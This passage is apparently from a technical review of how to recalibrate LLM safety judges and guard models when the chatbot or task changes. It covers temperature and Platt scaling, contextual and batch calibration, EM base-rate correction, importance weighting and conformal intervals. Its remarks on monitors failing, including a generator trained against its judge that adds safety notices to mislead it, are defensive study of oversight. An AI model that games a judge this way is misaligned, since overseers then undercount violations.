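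For *Zuse*, the average calibration error was 3.5% when measured separately on each data source, more than twice the pooled figure. The model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others, so pooling partly cancelled the errors. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found a similar problem in small classifiers that predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Classifiers trained on English still ranked cases usefully in other languages, but the same predicted value could correspond to different success rates. According to the paper, averaging can partly cancel opposite errors.

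Pooled agreement figures can likewise hide low agreement in one language. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, human reviewers accepted more than 87% of a judge's labels. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators across South Asian languages. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers whether researchers validated their judge in every language they used it on and gave statistical confidence estimates for each.

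## Do temperature and Platt scaling survive the move to new outputs?

Du and colleagues lowered calibration error by fitting a separate temperature for each language, but this took 500 labelled items for each one. Most operators would prefer to fit a recalibration map once, on outputs they have already labelled, and keep using it. Whether that works depends on what the map learns from those outputs.

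### How the maps work

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the log-odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), then convert the result back into a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Temperature scaling: σ(log-odds / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × log-odds + b)

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces the log-odds to 1.47, a probability of 0.81. Platt scaling with a slope a of 0.5 and an intercept b of −1 reduces them to 0.47, a probability of 0.62. A slope of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2, so the intercept causes the whole difference.

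| Raw score | T = 2 | Slope 0.5, intercept −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged because it divides the log-odds by the temperature, and the log-odds of 0.5 are zero. Platt scaling can change that score because it also adds an intercept. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the intercept corrects a model that predicts the positive class too often or too rarely. Temperature scaling is the special case in which the intercept is zero.

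An analyst fits either map by choosing the parameters that minimize average log loss on the calibration set. For the ten invented outputs in the first section, the best temperature is about 1.35, which lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.90.

Isotonic regression and beta calibration are more flexible. Isotonic regression, which has no fixed formula, sorts the outputs by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever the violation rate would otherwise fall as the score rises. On the same ten outputs, it gives 0 to every score up to 0.20, 0.5 to scores from 0.40 to 0.90, and 1 to scores of 0.95. Those zeros and ones show that it can badly overfit a small sample. Beta calibration gives ln(s) and −ln(1 − s) separate slopes and adds an intercept, so it can adjust high and low scores by different amounts. With equal slopes, it reduces to Platt scaling.

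No map can recover information that the score lacks. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected squared error into noise in the outcomes, information hidden by the score, and error in the map. Changing the map changes only the last part. In the first section's example, answers scored 0.8 are violations 95% of the time for one chatbot and 65% for the other. Any map has to give these answers the same number, because they have the same score. For an equal mix of the two chatbots' answers, the best number is 0.80, with an expected squared error of 0.16. Of that, 0.0225 comes from not knowing which chatbot wrote the answer.

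### Moving a map from one task to another

Afrin and Shihab ran the most extensive test of such maps on LLM judges. Their judges scored correctness, so the base rate here is the share of correct answers. The eight tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, two kinds of yes/no question, finding answers in a passage, summarization, programming, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, answered 40 items per task. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned a number between 0 and 1.

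For each judge and task, the researchers fitted maps on 24 of the 40 answers. They then applied each map to 24 answers from every other task and compared the resulting Brier score with that of the raw scores. With eight tasks, there are 56 transfers per judge. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers, four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion gave 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 56. Repeating the test with the eight original judges on answers from a second generator, Llama 3.2 1B, added 448 more, for a total of 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

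The table covers the eight original judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement, and the last two columns show the share of transfers in which the map worsened the Brier score.

| Map | Fitted on | Change in Brier score, first generator | Made worse, first generator | Made worse, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 source answers | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt | 24 source answers | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
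| Beta | 24 source answers | −0.046 | 34% | 25% |
| Isotonic | 24 source answers | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
| Temperature | the seven other tasks, pooled | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Temperature | 16 target answers | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt | 16 target answers | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |

Temperature scaling held up much better than Platt scaling on the new outputs. It also did better on the second generator and across ten random splits of the data. But the intervals are wide because the data cover only eight judges and eight tasks. The 95% interval for the share made worse is 2 to 26% for source-fitted temperature scaling, 18 to 48% for source-fitted Platt scaling, and 0 to 24% for temperature scaling fitted on the target. The data therefore do not show that fitting the temperature on 16 target labels works better than fitting it on the source, although it did better on average on both generators.

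Pooling the seven other tasks gave temperature scaling about seven times as much data. The average improvement grew slightly, but so did the share of transfers that got worse. More source data of this kind seems to make little difference to temperature scaling, which has only one parameter.

Source-fitted temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.267. That is still worse than always answering 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the base rate. Even fitting the temperature on target answers only lowered the score to 0.243. The judges ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, and were far too confident, so much of the benefit of temperature scaling probably came from moving extreme scores towards 0.5.

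### Why did Platt scaling do worse?

One possible reason is that the fitted intercept depends on the source's base rate. As an earlier section showed, a change in the base rate alone multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor at every score. This adds a constant to the log-odds, so the correct intercept changes by that constant. If the violation rate falls from 20% on the source to 2% on the target, the constant is −ln(12.25), or about −2.5. If the map in the first table, with an intercept of −1, was correct on the source, the target would need an intercept of −3.5, and a raw score of 0.95 should become 0.12 instead of 0.62.

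The problem is clearest when the fitted slope is close to zero, because the Platt map then gives every answer roughly the source's base rate, whatever the judge's score. This happened in 20.3% of Afrin and Shihab's source-fitted maps. If 22 of 24 source answers were correct, such a map would give every target answer about a 92% chance of being correct. If only a quarter of the target answers were correct, its Brier score would be 0.63.

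An alternative explanation is that 24 answers are too few to fit two parameters. If 22 of them are correct, the slope depends on just two mistakes. Afrin and Shihab attribute the collapsed slopes to very high or very low accuracy on small source samples.

Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, though. Platt scaling made 34% of transfers worse when fitted on 24 source answers, but 12% when fitted on 16 target answers. Something about the source data must have produced a poor fit for the target. The base rate is a plausible cause, but the right slope may also differ between tasks, and the study does not separate the two. A direct test would keep the slope fitted on the source and refit only the intercept on the target.

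Some researchers prefer Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could raise ECE by up to 0.18. It argues that because Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, there is usually no reason to restrict the calibration map to one parameter. This is a good argument when the map will be used on outputs like those in the calibration set, but on other outputs the extra parameter may reflect a pattern that no longer holds.

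Choosing a scaling method for compliance judges is harder than the results in the table suggest, because temperature scaling also introduces bias. It pulls scores, and therefore their average, towards 0.5. A base rate of 50% is a reasonable guess for tasks on which accuracy varies widely, but a poor one for a chatbot that breaks a rule in 2% of its outputs.

Consider an extreme case, a judge whose scores are as often high as low and carry no information. Platt scaling would give every output the source's base rate, and temperature scaling would give every output 0.5. These are the resulting Brier scores:

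| Base rate on source | Base rate on target | Platt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In the second row, Platt scaling's estimate of 0.20 is ten times too high, but it is still much closer to 0.02 than temperature scaling's 0.50. Real judges carry some information, so the difference would usually be smaller. Platt scaling could well be the safer choice if violations are rare on both source and target, but nobody seems to have tested this on compliance judges.

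### Stronger judges and worse decisions

Platt scaling fitted on source answers did more harm to the judges that started out better. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average Brier score rose from 0.299 to 0.317, and 55% of transfers got worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt scaling fitted on 16 target answers lowered both scores to about 0.18.

A likely reason is that even a crude correction can help a very overconfident judge, while a wrong one can do more harm to a judge whose probabilities are already better. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because it includes only one frontier judge. Still, it gives operators of current judges a reason not to assume that a better model makes recalibration safer.

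Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions. In a separate test, the researchers accepted an answer if its probability of being correct was at least 0.5, and otherwise abstained with a penalty of 0.5. After they fitted Platt scaling on the other seven tasks, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were 1, the average at this acceptance rate could not exceed 0.685. The scheme must therefore include some larger penalty, which makes the size of the increase hard to interpret, though the fall in acceptances is clear.

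Applying an increasing map to the scores and then a fixed threshold is equivalent to moving the threshold on the raw scores. After Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, a corrected score reaches 0.5 only when the raw score reaches 0.88. Temperature scaling leaves decisions unchanged only at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose an operator blocks outputs that score above 0.1, the threshold at which blocking became worthwhile in the first section's example. After temperature scaling with T = 2, the operator would block every output with a raw score above 0.012. This is an improvement if the corrected probabilities are right for the new outputs, but if they are wrong, the operator may block many harmless answers.

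### What the transfers leave open

Afrin and Shihab fitted and tested every calibration map on the same generator's answers, and used the second generator only to repeat the experiment, so none of their 1,176 transfers moves a map from one generator to another. Their results show what happens when the task changes, which usually alters the questions, the form of the answers and the base rate all at once. Replacing one chatbot with another could be a milder change if the two are similar, or a different kind of change if the new one was trained to refuse in a different way.

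The two generators had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so their mistakes were probably easier to spot than a modern chatbot's. Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so chance alone could make a map look harmful or helpful in any one transfer. On summarization, most of the labels came from a small language model, and the main measure of overlap with the reference was inconclusive on 65% of the items. The judges also had a reference answer to compare with, whereas a compliance judge has only a written rule, which it often has to interpret.

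Agnihotri and Kapoor's Platt map, fitted on other models' answers, remained useful on a new generator, but the result covers only one judge on mathematics problems. The closest evidence for judges of harmful content comes from guard models.

### One temperature for many guard benchmarks

Temperature scaling can work very well when the source and target are alike. Calibrated confidence should stay reliable on new data from the same distribution, according to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), which uses Platt scaling for language tasks. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested this for temperature scaling with six general-purpose models as content moderators. Hu pooled about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on a random half, and measured calibration on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, including a drop from 19.8% to 3.5% for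 Mistral 7B.

The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The highest was for Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items. Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias toward one label, so the fit instead moved all the model's scores much closer to 0.5. At T = 9, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68 and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.32. Probabilities in this range can be reasonable on Hu's data, where half the items were harmful. On a service where 2% of outputs break the rule, a minimum of about 0.32 would be too high to be useful.

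In the harder test, Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and applied it to all their other benchmarks. XSTest is a benchmark of 450 user prompts, including many safe ones that resemble unsafe ones. Three of the nine guards classify only responses, and the paper lists XSTest as a set of prompts, so it is unclear what those three received during fitting.

On the four benchmarks of chatbot responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but usually not by much. The average across all nine fell from 21.3% to 19.8%. Calibration got worse in 11 of the 36 combinations of guard and benchmark. The exception was MD-Judge, which had the lowest error to begin with. Its ECE rose on all four benchmarks, from an average of 11.4% to 14.5%. In the previous experiment, the correction likewise did the most harm to the stronger judges, which had the least error to correct.

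The fixed temperature raised ECE most often on WildGuardMix, where only 17% of responses are unsafe. ECE rose there for six of the nine guards, compared with 5 of 27 cases across the other three benchmarks, where 45 to 55% of responses are unsafe. XSTest is also close to balanced, with 44% unsafe prompts. This pattern fits the concern that a temperature fitted on balanced data pulls scores too close to 0.5 when violations are rarer, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

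Target labels helped again. With 100 labelled items from WildGuardMix's own training data, the team fitted new temperatures for the three Llama-Guard models. These are the ECEs on WildGuardMix responses, in percent:

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
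| Llama-Guard 3 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

### Did one temperature even out the differences between generators?

Liu and colleagues also applied the XSTest temperatures to the ten chatbots from an earlier section. Average ECE over the chatbots fell by up to 2.7 points for eight guards and rose by 0.7 points for MD-Judge. Calibration got worse in 18 of the 90 combinations of guard and chatbot.

Temperature scaling hardly changed the differences between chatbots. The gap between Llama-Guard's highest and lowest ECE shrank from 39 points to 38, and WildGuard's stayed at 28. This is expected if different chatbots need different corrections, since a single temperature can fix only the error they share.

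Pooling the outputs makes recalibration look much more effective than averaging over chatbots does. On all 602 outputs together, Llama-Guard 3's ECE fell from 20.8% to 8.8%. Averaged over the ten chatbots, it fell only from 27.8% to 25.8%. Small samples are unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the two final figures. As with the permissive Aegis earlier, opposite errors on different chatbots probably cancelled in the pooled set.

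### A calibration set with almost no safe text

Target labels help only if the calibration set resembles the data the judge will score in use. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a small Polish classifier that detects five kinds of harmful text. They tested it on 520 adversarial prompts, 97% of which concern crime. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on the source data raised the average F1 score over the five categories only from 0.18 to 0.22. Thresholds chosen on the target prompts themselves raised it to 0.60.

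Górski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling transfers and the other two maps do not. But they fitted its temperatures on 172 labelled prompts from the target and used a later version of the classifier, so the comparison mostly shows how much target labels help.

It also shows how fitting to target labels can go wrong. The 172 prompts contained almost no safe text, so nothing in the fit penalized flagging everything. For crime, the fit produced a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025. The temperature raised a typical safe text's score from about 0.04 to about 0.3, and the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting on a balanced set cut the share of safe texts flagged to 5.5%, but the average F1 score on the adversarial prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50. An operator who collects labels only from red-team attacks or from outputs the judge has already flagged could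 make the same mistake.

### Corrections from blank inputs and unlabelled batches

Two other methods, which need no labelled data, are meant to correct a guard model's bias toward one label. *UniGuard* (2026) uses one of them, contextual calibration, as a baseline for guard models, alongside temperature scaling.

Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. It then divides each label's probability on the actual input by its probability on the blank input, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. In log-odds, this is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept taken from the blank input.

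Batch calibration replaces the guard's probabilities for a blank input with its average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled outputs. Liu and colleagues used each entire test set as the batch. The table gives average ECEs on the four response benchmarks, in percent. The first column of figures gives the guard's probability of "safe" when both the user's message and the response are blank.

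| Guard | "Safe" for blank input | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard 2 | 99.2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 98.8 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 98.8 | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 91.7 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 89.3 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 77.7 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
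| Llama-Guard | 73.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Aegis (permissive) | 53.1 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Aegis (defensive) | 29.4 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |

Contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse and nearly tripled MD-Judge's error. The first column suggests why. A blank response is safe, and Llama-Guard 2 correctly gives it a 99.2% chance of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this confidence as a bias and multiplies the odds of a violation by 124, so a score of 0.05 becomes 0.87. The defensive version of Aegis does have a bias, because it rates a blank response as more likely unsafe than safe. Removing that bias lowered its ECE by 7 points.

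On user prompts, the method appears to do better, lowering average ECE for five of six guards. But two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so any correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" looks good on them. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on those two but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where about a third of prompts are unsafe. Without the two all-unsafe benchmarks, average ECE fell for only two guards, Llama-Guard and the defensive Aegis.

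A different flaw of batch calibration is that it adjusts scores as if each label should be about equally common in the batch. On the three roughly balanced response benchmarks, it raised ECE in only 1 of 27 cases. On WildGuardMix, where 17% of responses are unsafe, it raised ECE for seven of the nine guards, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 7.7% to 22.9%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that uneven base rates are the cause.

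The error could be much larger for a compliance judge. If 2% of a chatbot's outputs break the rule, a well-calibrated judge's scores average 0.02, and batch calibration multiplies the judge's odds of a violation by 49. That would raise a correct score of 0.05 to 0.72.

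## Can a judge be recalibrated for a new generator without new labels?

Soon after switching chatbots, an operator has thousands of outputs from the new one and the judge's score for each, but few or no labels. Recalibrating the judge from those scores alone would avoid most of the cost. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can do this for every possible target. Any method that uses no new labels relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

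### Why an assumption is necessary

The proof uses the pair of targets from an earlier section. A quarter of the outputs break the rule in one target and three quarters in the other, but the two look identical without labels. In the simplest version, every output is the same text with the same score, so any method must return the same probability q for both targets. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| on one target and |q − 3/4| on the other. The two errors sum to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. Returning q = 1/2 gives an error of exactly 1/4 on both targets, and any other value does worse on one of them. More unlabelled outputs would not help, since they would all look the same.

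When the text alone determines the label, a similar argument applies to texts unlike any that people have labelled. The operator's labels are consistent with all of the new texts breaking the rule, and also with none of them breaking it. If the method's probabilities average q, its error is 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, so the larger error is at least 1/2.

Both arguments concern the worst case, so a method can still do well on a real chatbot if its assumption holds for that chatbot. Label shift and covariate shift are two such assumptions, and each leads to a different correction.

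### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift, as an earlier section showed, multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor at every score. If π is the base rate on the source and π′ the base rate on the target, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

In the earlier example, where the base rate fell from 20% to 2%, the factor is 0.082, which lowers the probability that a flagged output is a violation from 0.69 to 0.155.

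The operator still has to estimate π′. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed doing this from unlabelled scores with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out step by step. The operator starts with the old base rate as the estimate of π′, corrects every score with the formula above, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate. The operator then corrects the original scores again with the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

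Here is the procedure for the same example, in which the judge flags 116 of every 1,000 new outputs:

| Round | Assumed base rate | Flagged output | Passed output | Average over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 2.7% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 40.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 34.2% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Final | 2.0% | 15.5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The estimate settles at 2% after a few dozen rounds because the average corrected score then equals the assumed base rate. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), solving for that rate directly is more efficient than iterating when there are only two labels.

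The method needs a judge whose scores at least partly separate violations from compliant outputs. If both kinds of output receive the same scores, the average of the corrected scores equals whatever base rate the operator assumed, so the estimate never changes. Assuming label shift would therefore not help with the two targets in the proof, where every output has the same score.

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* also proves that EM finds the right base rate under a slightly weaker assumption. The score distributions for violations and compliant outputs may both change, as long as the ratio between them at each score stays the same. For example, a new generator could write more borderline answers of both kinds, and the estimate would still be right if a score of 0.5 were as strong evidence of a violation as before.

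### What the base-rate correction needs from the scores

EM treats the judge's scores as the true probabilities on the source. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes a variant that, for this reason, calibrates the scores first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the algorithm is certain to reach the true base rate only under complete calibration, not a weaker form.

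Temperature scaling is a poor choice for this step. On a set of labelled images, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that temperature-scaled predictions gave systematically wrong class proportions, even on new images from the same distribution. Suppose temperature scaling leaves a judge's scores averaging 0.30 on a source where 20% of outputs are violations. If the new generator produces the same kinds of output with the same violation rate, the excess would lead EM to overestimate that rate and raise every score.

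The paper's remedy is to add a bias term to temperature scaling, which is equivalent to Platt scaling when there are two labels. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), this combination did better than retraining the classifier with weights for the new base rates. The choice between the two scaling methods is still awkward for an operator, because temperature scaling held up better than Platt scaling when researchers moved the calibration maps between tasks without further correction.

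The assumption of label shift is easiest to defend when the operator caused the shift. Lee and colleagues note that people often build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, but later evaluate outputs that reflect realistic use. If an operator fills half of a calibration set with randomly chosen violations from the same chatbot, only the base rate differs from normal traffic, and the formula above corrects for that difference exactly.

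There is no such assurance with a new generator. In the earlier example, the new generator's violations were subtler but just as common. Because the judge flagged fewer outputs, EM would wrongly estimate that the base rate had fallen to 12.5%. It would then estimate the chance of a violation in a passed output at 1.6%, when the true chance is 10%. The correction would make the judge's most dangerous error worse, and the operator would conclude that the new generator was safer than the old one.

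### Reweighting the old labels

Under covariate shift, the operator can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of text that the new generator writes more often. The weight of a text x is w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x), the factor by which it has become more common. If L(x) is the expected loss on that text, such as the judge's squared error, then

average loss on the target = Σ P_target(x) L(x) = Σ P_source(x) w(x) L(x).

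L(x) is the same on both sides because the judge's score for a given text and the text's chance of breaking the rule have not changed. Fitting a recalibration map by minimizing the weighted loss on the source is therefore equivalent to fitting it on labelled target outputs. Statisticians call this method importance weighting.

It solves the problem of subtler violations, which EM could not. In that example, blunt violations disappeared and subtle ones rose from 40 to 200 per 1,000 outputs.

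| Old generator's labelled outputs | Number | Weight | Flagged, after weighting | Passed, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt violations | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle violations | 40 | 5 | 24 × 5 = 120 | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| Compliant outputs | 800 | 1 | 80 | 720 |
| Chance of a violation | | | 60% | 10% |

These are exactly the new generator's figures, and every label came from the old one.

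The weights come from a classifier trained to tell the old generator's texts from the new one's, which requires no labels about the rule. Given equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier would give a subtle violation a 5/6 chance of coming from the new generator. The weight is the odds, (5/6) / (1/6) = 5.

Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text the new generator writes must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the old generator had never written a subtle violation, the calibration set would contain none to multiply by five. Having only slight overlap is also a problem. With 199 blunt violations and one subtle one in the calibration set, the subtle one would get a weight of 200, and the estimate of how often the judge misses violations would depend on a single output.

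Analysts measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the table, the 1,000 labelled outputs have an effective sample size of 556. With only one subtle violation, it falls to about 25.

Covariate shift holds whenever the text determines the label, so the difficulty for a compliance judge is mostly whether the old and new generators' texts overlap, and how to describe those texts so that they can be compared.

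### Tests on constructed and real shifts

Afrin and Shihab tested both corrections on artificial shifts built from the records of 12 judges. They repeated each test 30 times per judge, using 200 source items and 2,000 target items. The table gives average Brier scores on the target. The estimated correction is EM for label shift and importance weighting in every other row. The last column uses the true weights or the true base rate.

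| Shift | Platt scaling alone | With estimated correction | With true correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real task changes | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Weighting had to matter under the strong covariate shift. Answers with scores below the median were correct 75% of the time and those above it only 25% of the time, a pattern that no Platt map with a positive slope can fit. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so plain Platt scaling fitted the high scores, and weighting shifted the fit to the low ones. Under the mild shift, plain Platt scaling already fitted well enough at both high and low scores, so weighting did not help.

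Under label shift, EM achieved about a third of the improvement that correcting with the true base rate would have given. Neither correction helped under conditional shift, where the meaning of the scores was reversed.

These constructed covariate shifts are simpler than a change of generator. The chance that an answer was correct depended only on its score, and that relationship was the same on source and target. But in the example of blunt and subtle violations, the new mix of texts changes the chance that a flagged text is a violation. The tests confirm that the weighting was implemented correctly, but they don't cover this kind of change, which matters most to an operator with a new chatbot.

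On real task changes, weighting made no difference on average, and EM made the scores worse. Platt scaling alone lowered the Brier score by 0.052 compared with the raw scores, but adding the EM correction raised it to 0.023 above them. The corrected scores were worse than the raw ones in 49% of the 448 transfers (95% interval 33 to 64%), compared with 34% for Platt scaling alone. On answers from the second generator, the shares were 59% with EM and 24% without it. EM was the only method in the study that raised the average Brier score on either generator.

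Afrin and Shihab conclude that changing the task does not cause pure label shift, which is plausible, since a judge that handles arithmetic well may be poor at code. But their EM estimates also rested on only 16 unlabelled scores per target, and the judges' average AUROC was 0.61. If a judge only flags or passes, that AUROC means its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.22. When half the outputs are flagged, the flag rate among 16 outputs has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Estimating the base rate requires dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.22, which raises the standard error to about 57 points. Estimates this noisy would often end at 0 or 100%, and the correction would then turn every score into a 0 or a 1. An operator with thousands of unlabelled outputs and a better judge would avoid this source of error.

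### Why weighting changed nothing

To estimate the weights, the researchers described each item by the words and word pairs in its question, giving more importance to rarer ones. Questions from different tasks, such as writing a Python function and solving a word problem about apples, share little distinctive vocabulary. The source and target questions therefore hardly overlapped in this representation, and the classifier told them apart almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0.

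The weights were nearly equal because, when no source question resembles the target, the classifier gives all the source questions a similarly low chance of belonging to the target. The researchers also capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest to average 1, so small differences between low weights disappeared. As a result, weighted Platt scaling was almost the same as ordinary Platt scaling.

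A classifier that separates old from new texts perfectly is a clearer warning of poor overlap than the effective sample size. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally suggest excellent overlap, so anyone who checks it without the classifier's result could be badly misled.

Question text is the wrong thing to compare when the generator changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about a model that answers questions with and without pressure from its peers. The questions are identical in both conditions, so every weight is 1 and weighting cannot correct for the change in the answers. The same is true when an operator replaces a chatbot but its users keep asking the same things.

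Including the answers creates the opposite problem. Chatbot answers have recognizable features, such as a common opening phrase or frequent bullet points, and a good classifier can learn to identify the chatbot from them. The old and new texts then stop overlapping, even if those features don't affect the judge. An operator needs a description just detailed enough to capture why the judge makes mistakes.

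### Weighting a summary of what drives the judge's errors

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose such a description in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, an ICML workshop paper. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), turns each input into a short structured summary and compares old and new outputs using only that summary. They argue that weighting by the full text fails because the text contains too much information.

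RoWCI uses conformal inference to produce an interval around a score. In the basic form of conformal inference, an analyst measures how far the scores are from the truth on a calibration set and finds the distance that, say, 90% of the errors fall within. Extending each new score by that distance in both directions gives intervals that contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The weighted form gives more weight to errors on kinds of output that have become more common.

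*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in a version adapted for training a generator. A fixed judge reads each output and fills in the summary, which has five components in the main experiments. A small model learns from labelled source outputs to predict the true reward from the summary, and the team measures the model's errors on a separate labelled calibration set. A classifier compares the summaries of old and new outputs to obtain the weights, and the weighted errors determine the width of each interval. If a new output has too much weight compared with the calibration outputs, its interval covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

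The method assumes that outputs with the same summary have about the same chance of each outcome in the source and the target, and that every summary in the target also occurs in the source. Whether this is true depends on what the summary includes. In the earlier example of a generator trained against its judge, training made safety notices 20 times as common. If the summary records whether an output contains a notice, the old outputs that contain one get a weight of 20, and the estimated violation rate at the low score rises from 4% to the correct 54%. If the summary contains only the judge's score, the estimate stays at 4%. The method can therefore correct for safety notices only if someone already suspects that they mislead the judge and includes them in the summary.

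Noh and colleagues report that RoWCI's intervals came closer to the target coverage than those of other methods, and that its guarantees were more stable, when the model, response policy or topic changed. Of these changes, a new response policy is probably the most similar to a new chatbot.

*Range-GRPO* includes a small test with a generator that changes continually. Lee, Noh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to choose the top-ranked word from a list of ten and updated the weights from unlabelled answers during training. Intervals built for 90% coverage contained the true reward about 93% of the time, but they were wide, covering 36 to 43% of the scale on average. The test also used no language-model judge, and the summaries came from simple features such as word frequency. The main experiments do use a judge, but there the team assesses the method mainly by the trained generator's accuracy,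 which is only indirect evidence about the intervals.

An interval also doesn't provide a calibrated probability. An output either breaks the rule (1) or doesn't (0), so an interval of 0 to 0.12 rules out a violation, while one from 0 to 1 rules out nothing. *CS-WCP* (2026), which constructs sets of possible verdicts for a changing mix of known groups, recommends treating a large set as an abstention. An operator could likewise send outputs with wide intervals to a person, but would still lack the probability needed to set a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is.

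Rare violations weaken the guarantee further, because it holds only on average across outputs. If 2% of a chatbot's outputs break the rule, a method that gives every output an interval of 0 to 0.12 is right 98% of the time, which exceeds the promised 90%, even though it misses every violation.

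## Can error rates measured on one generator correct the violation count of another?

A safety team that only wants a new chatbot's base rate of violations can estimate it from the judge's verdicts if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The team already has both figures for the old chatbot and would like to reuse them instead of paying for new labels.

### From flags to violations

The equation from the first section's ten-output example has this general form, where π is the base rate:

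flag rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

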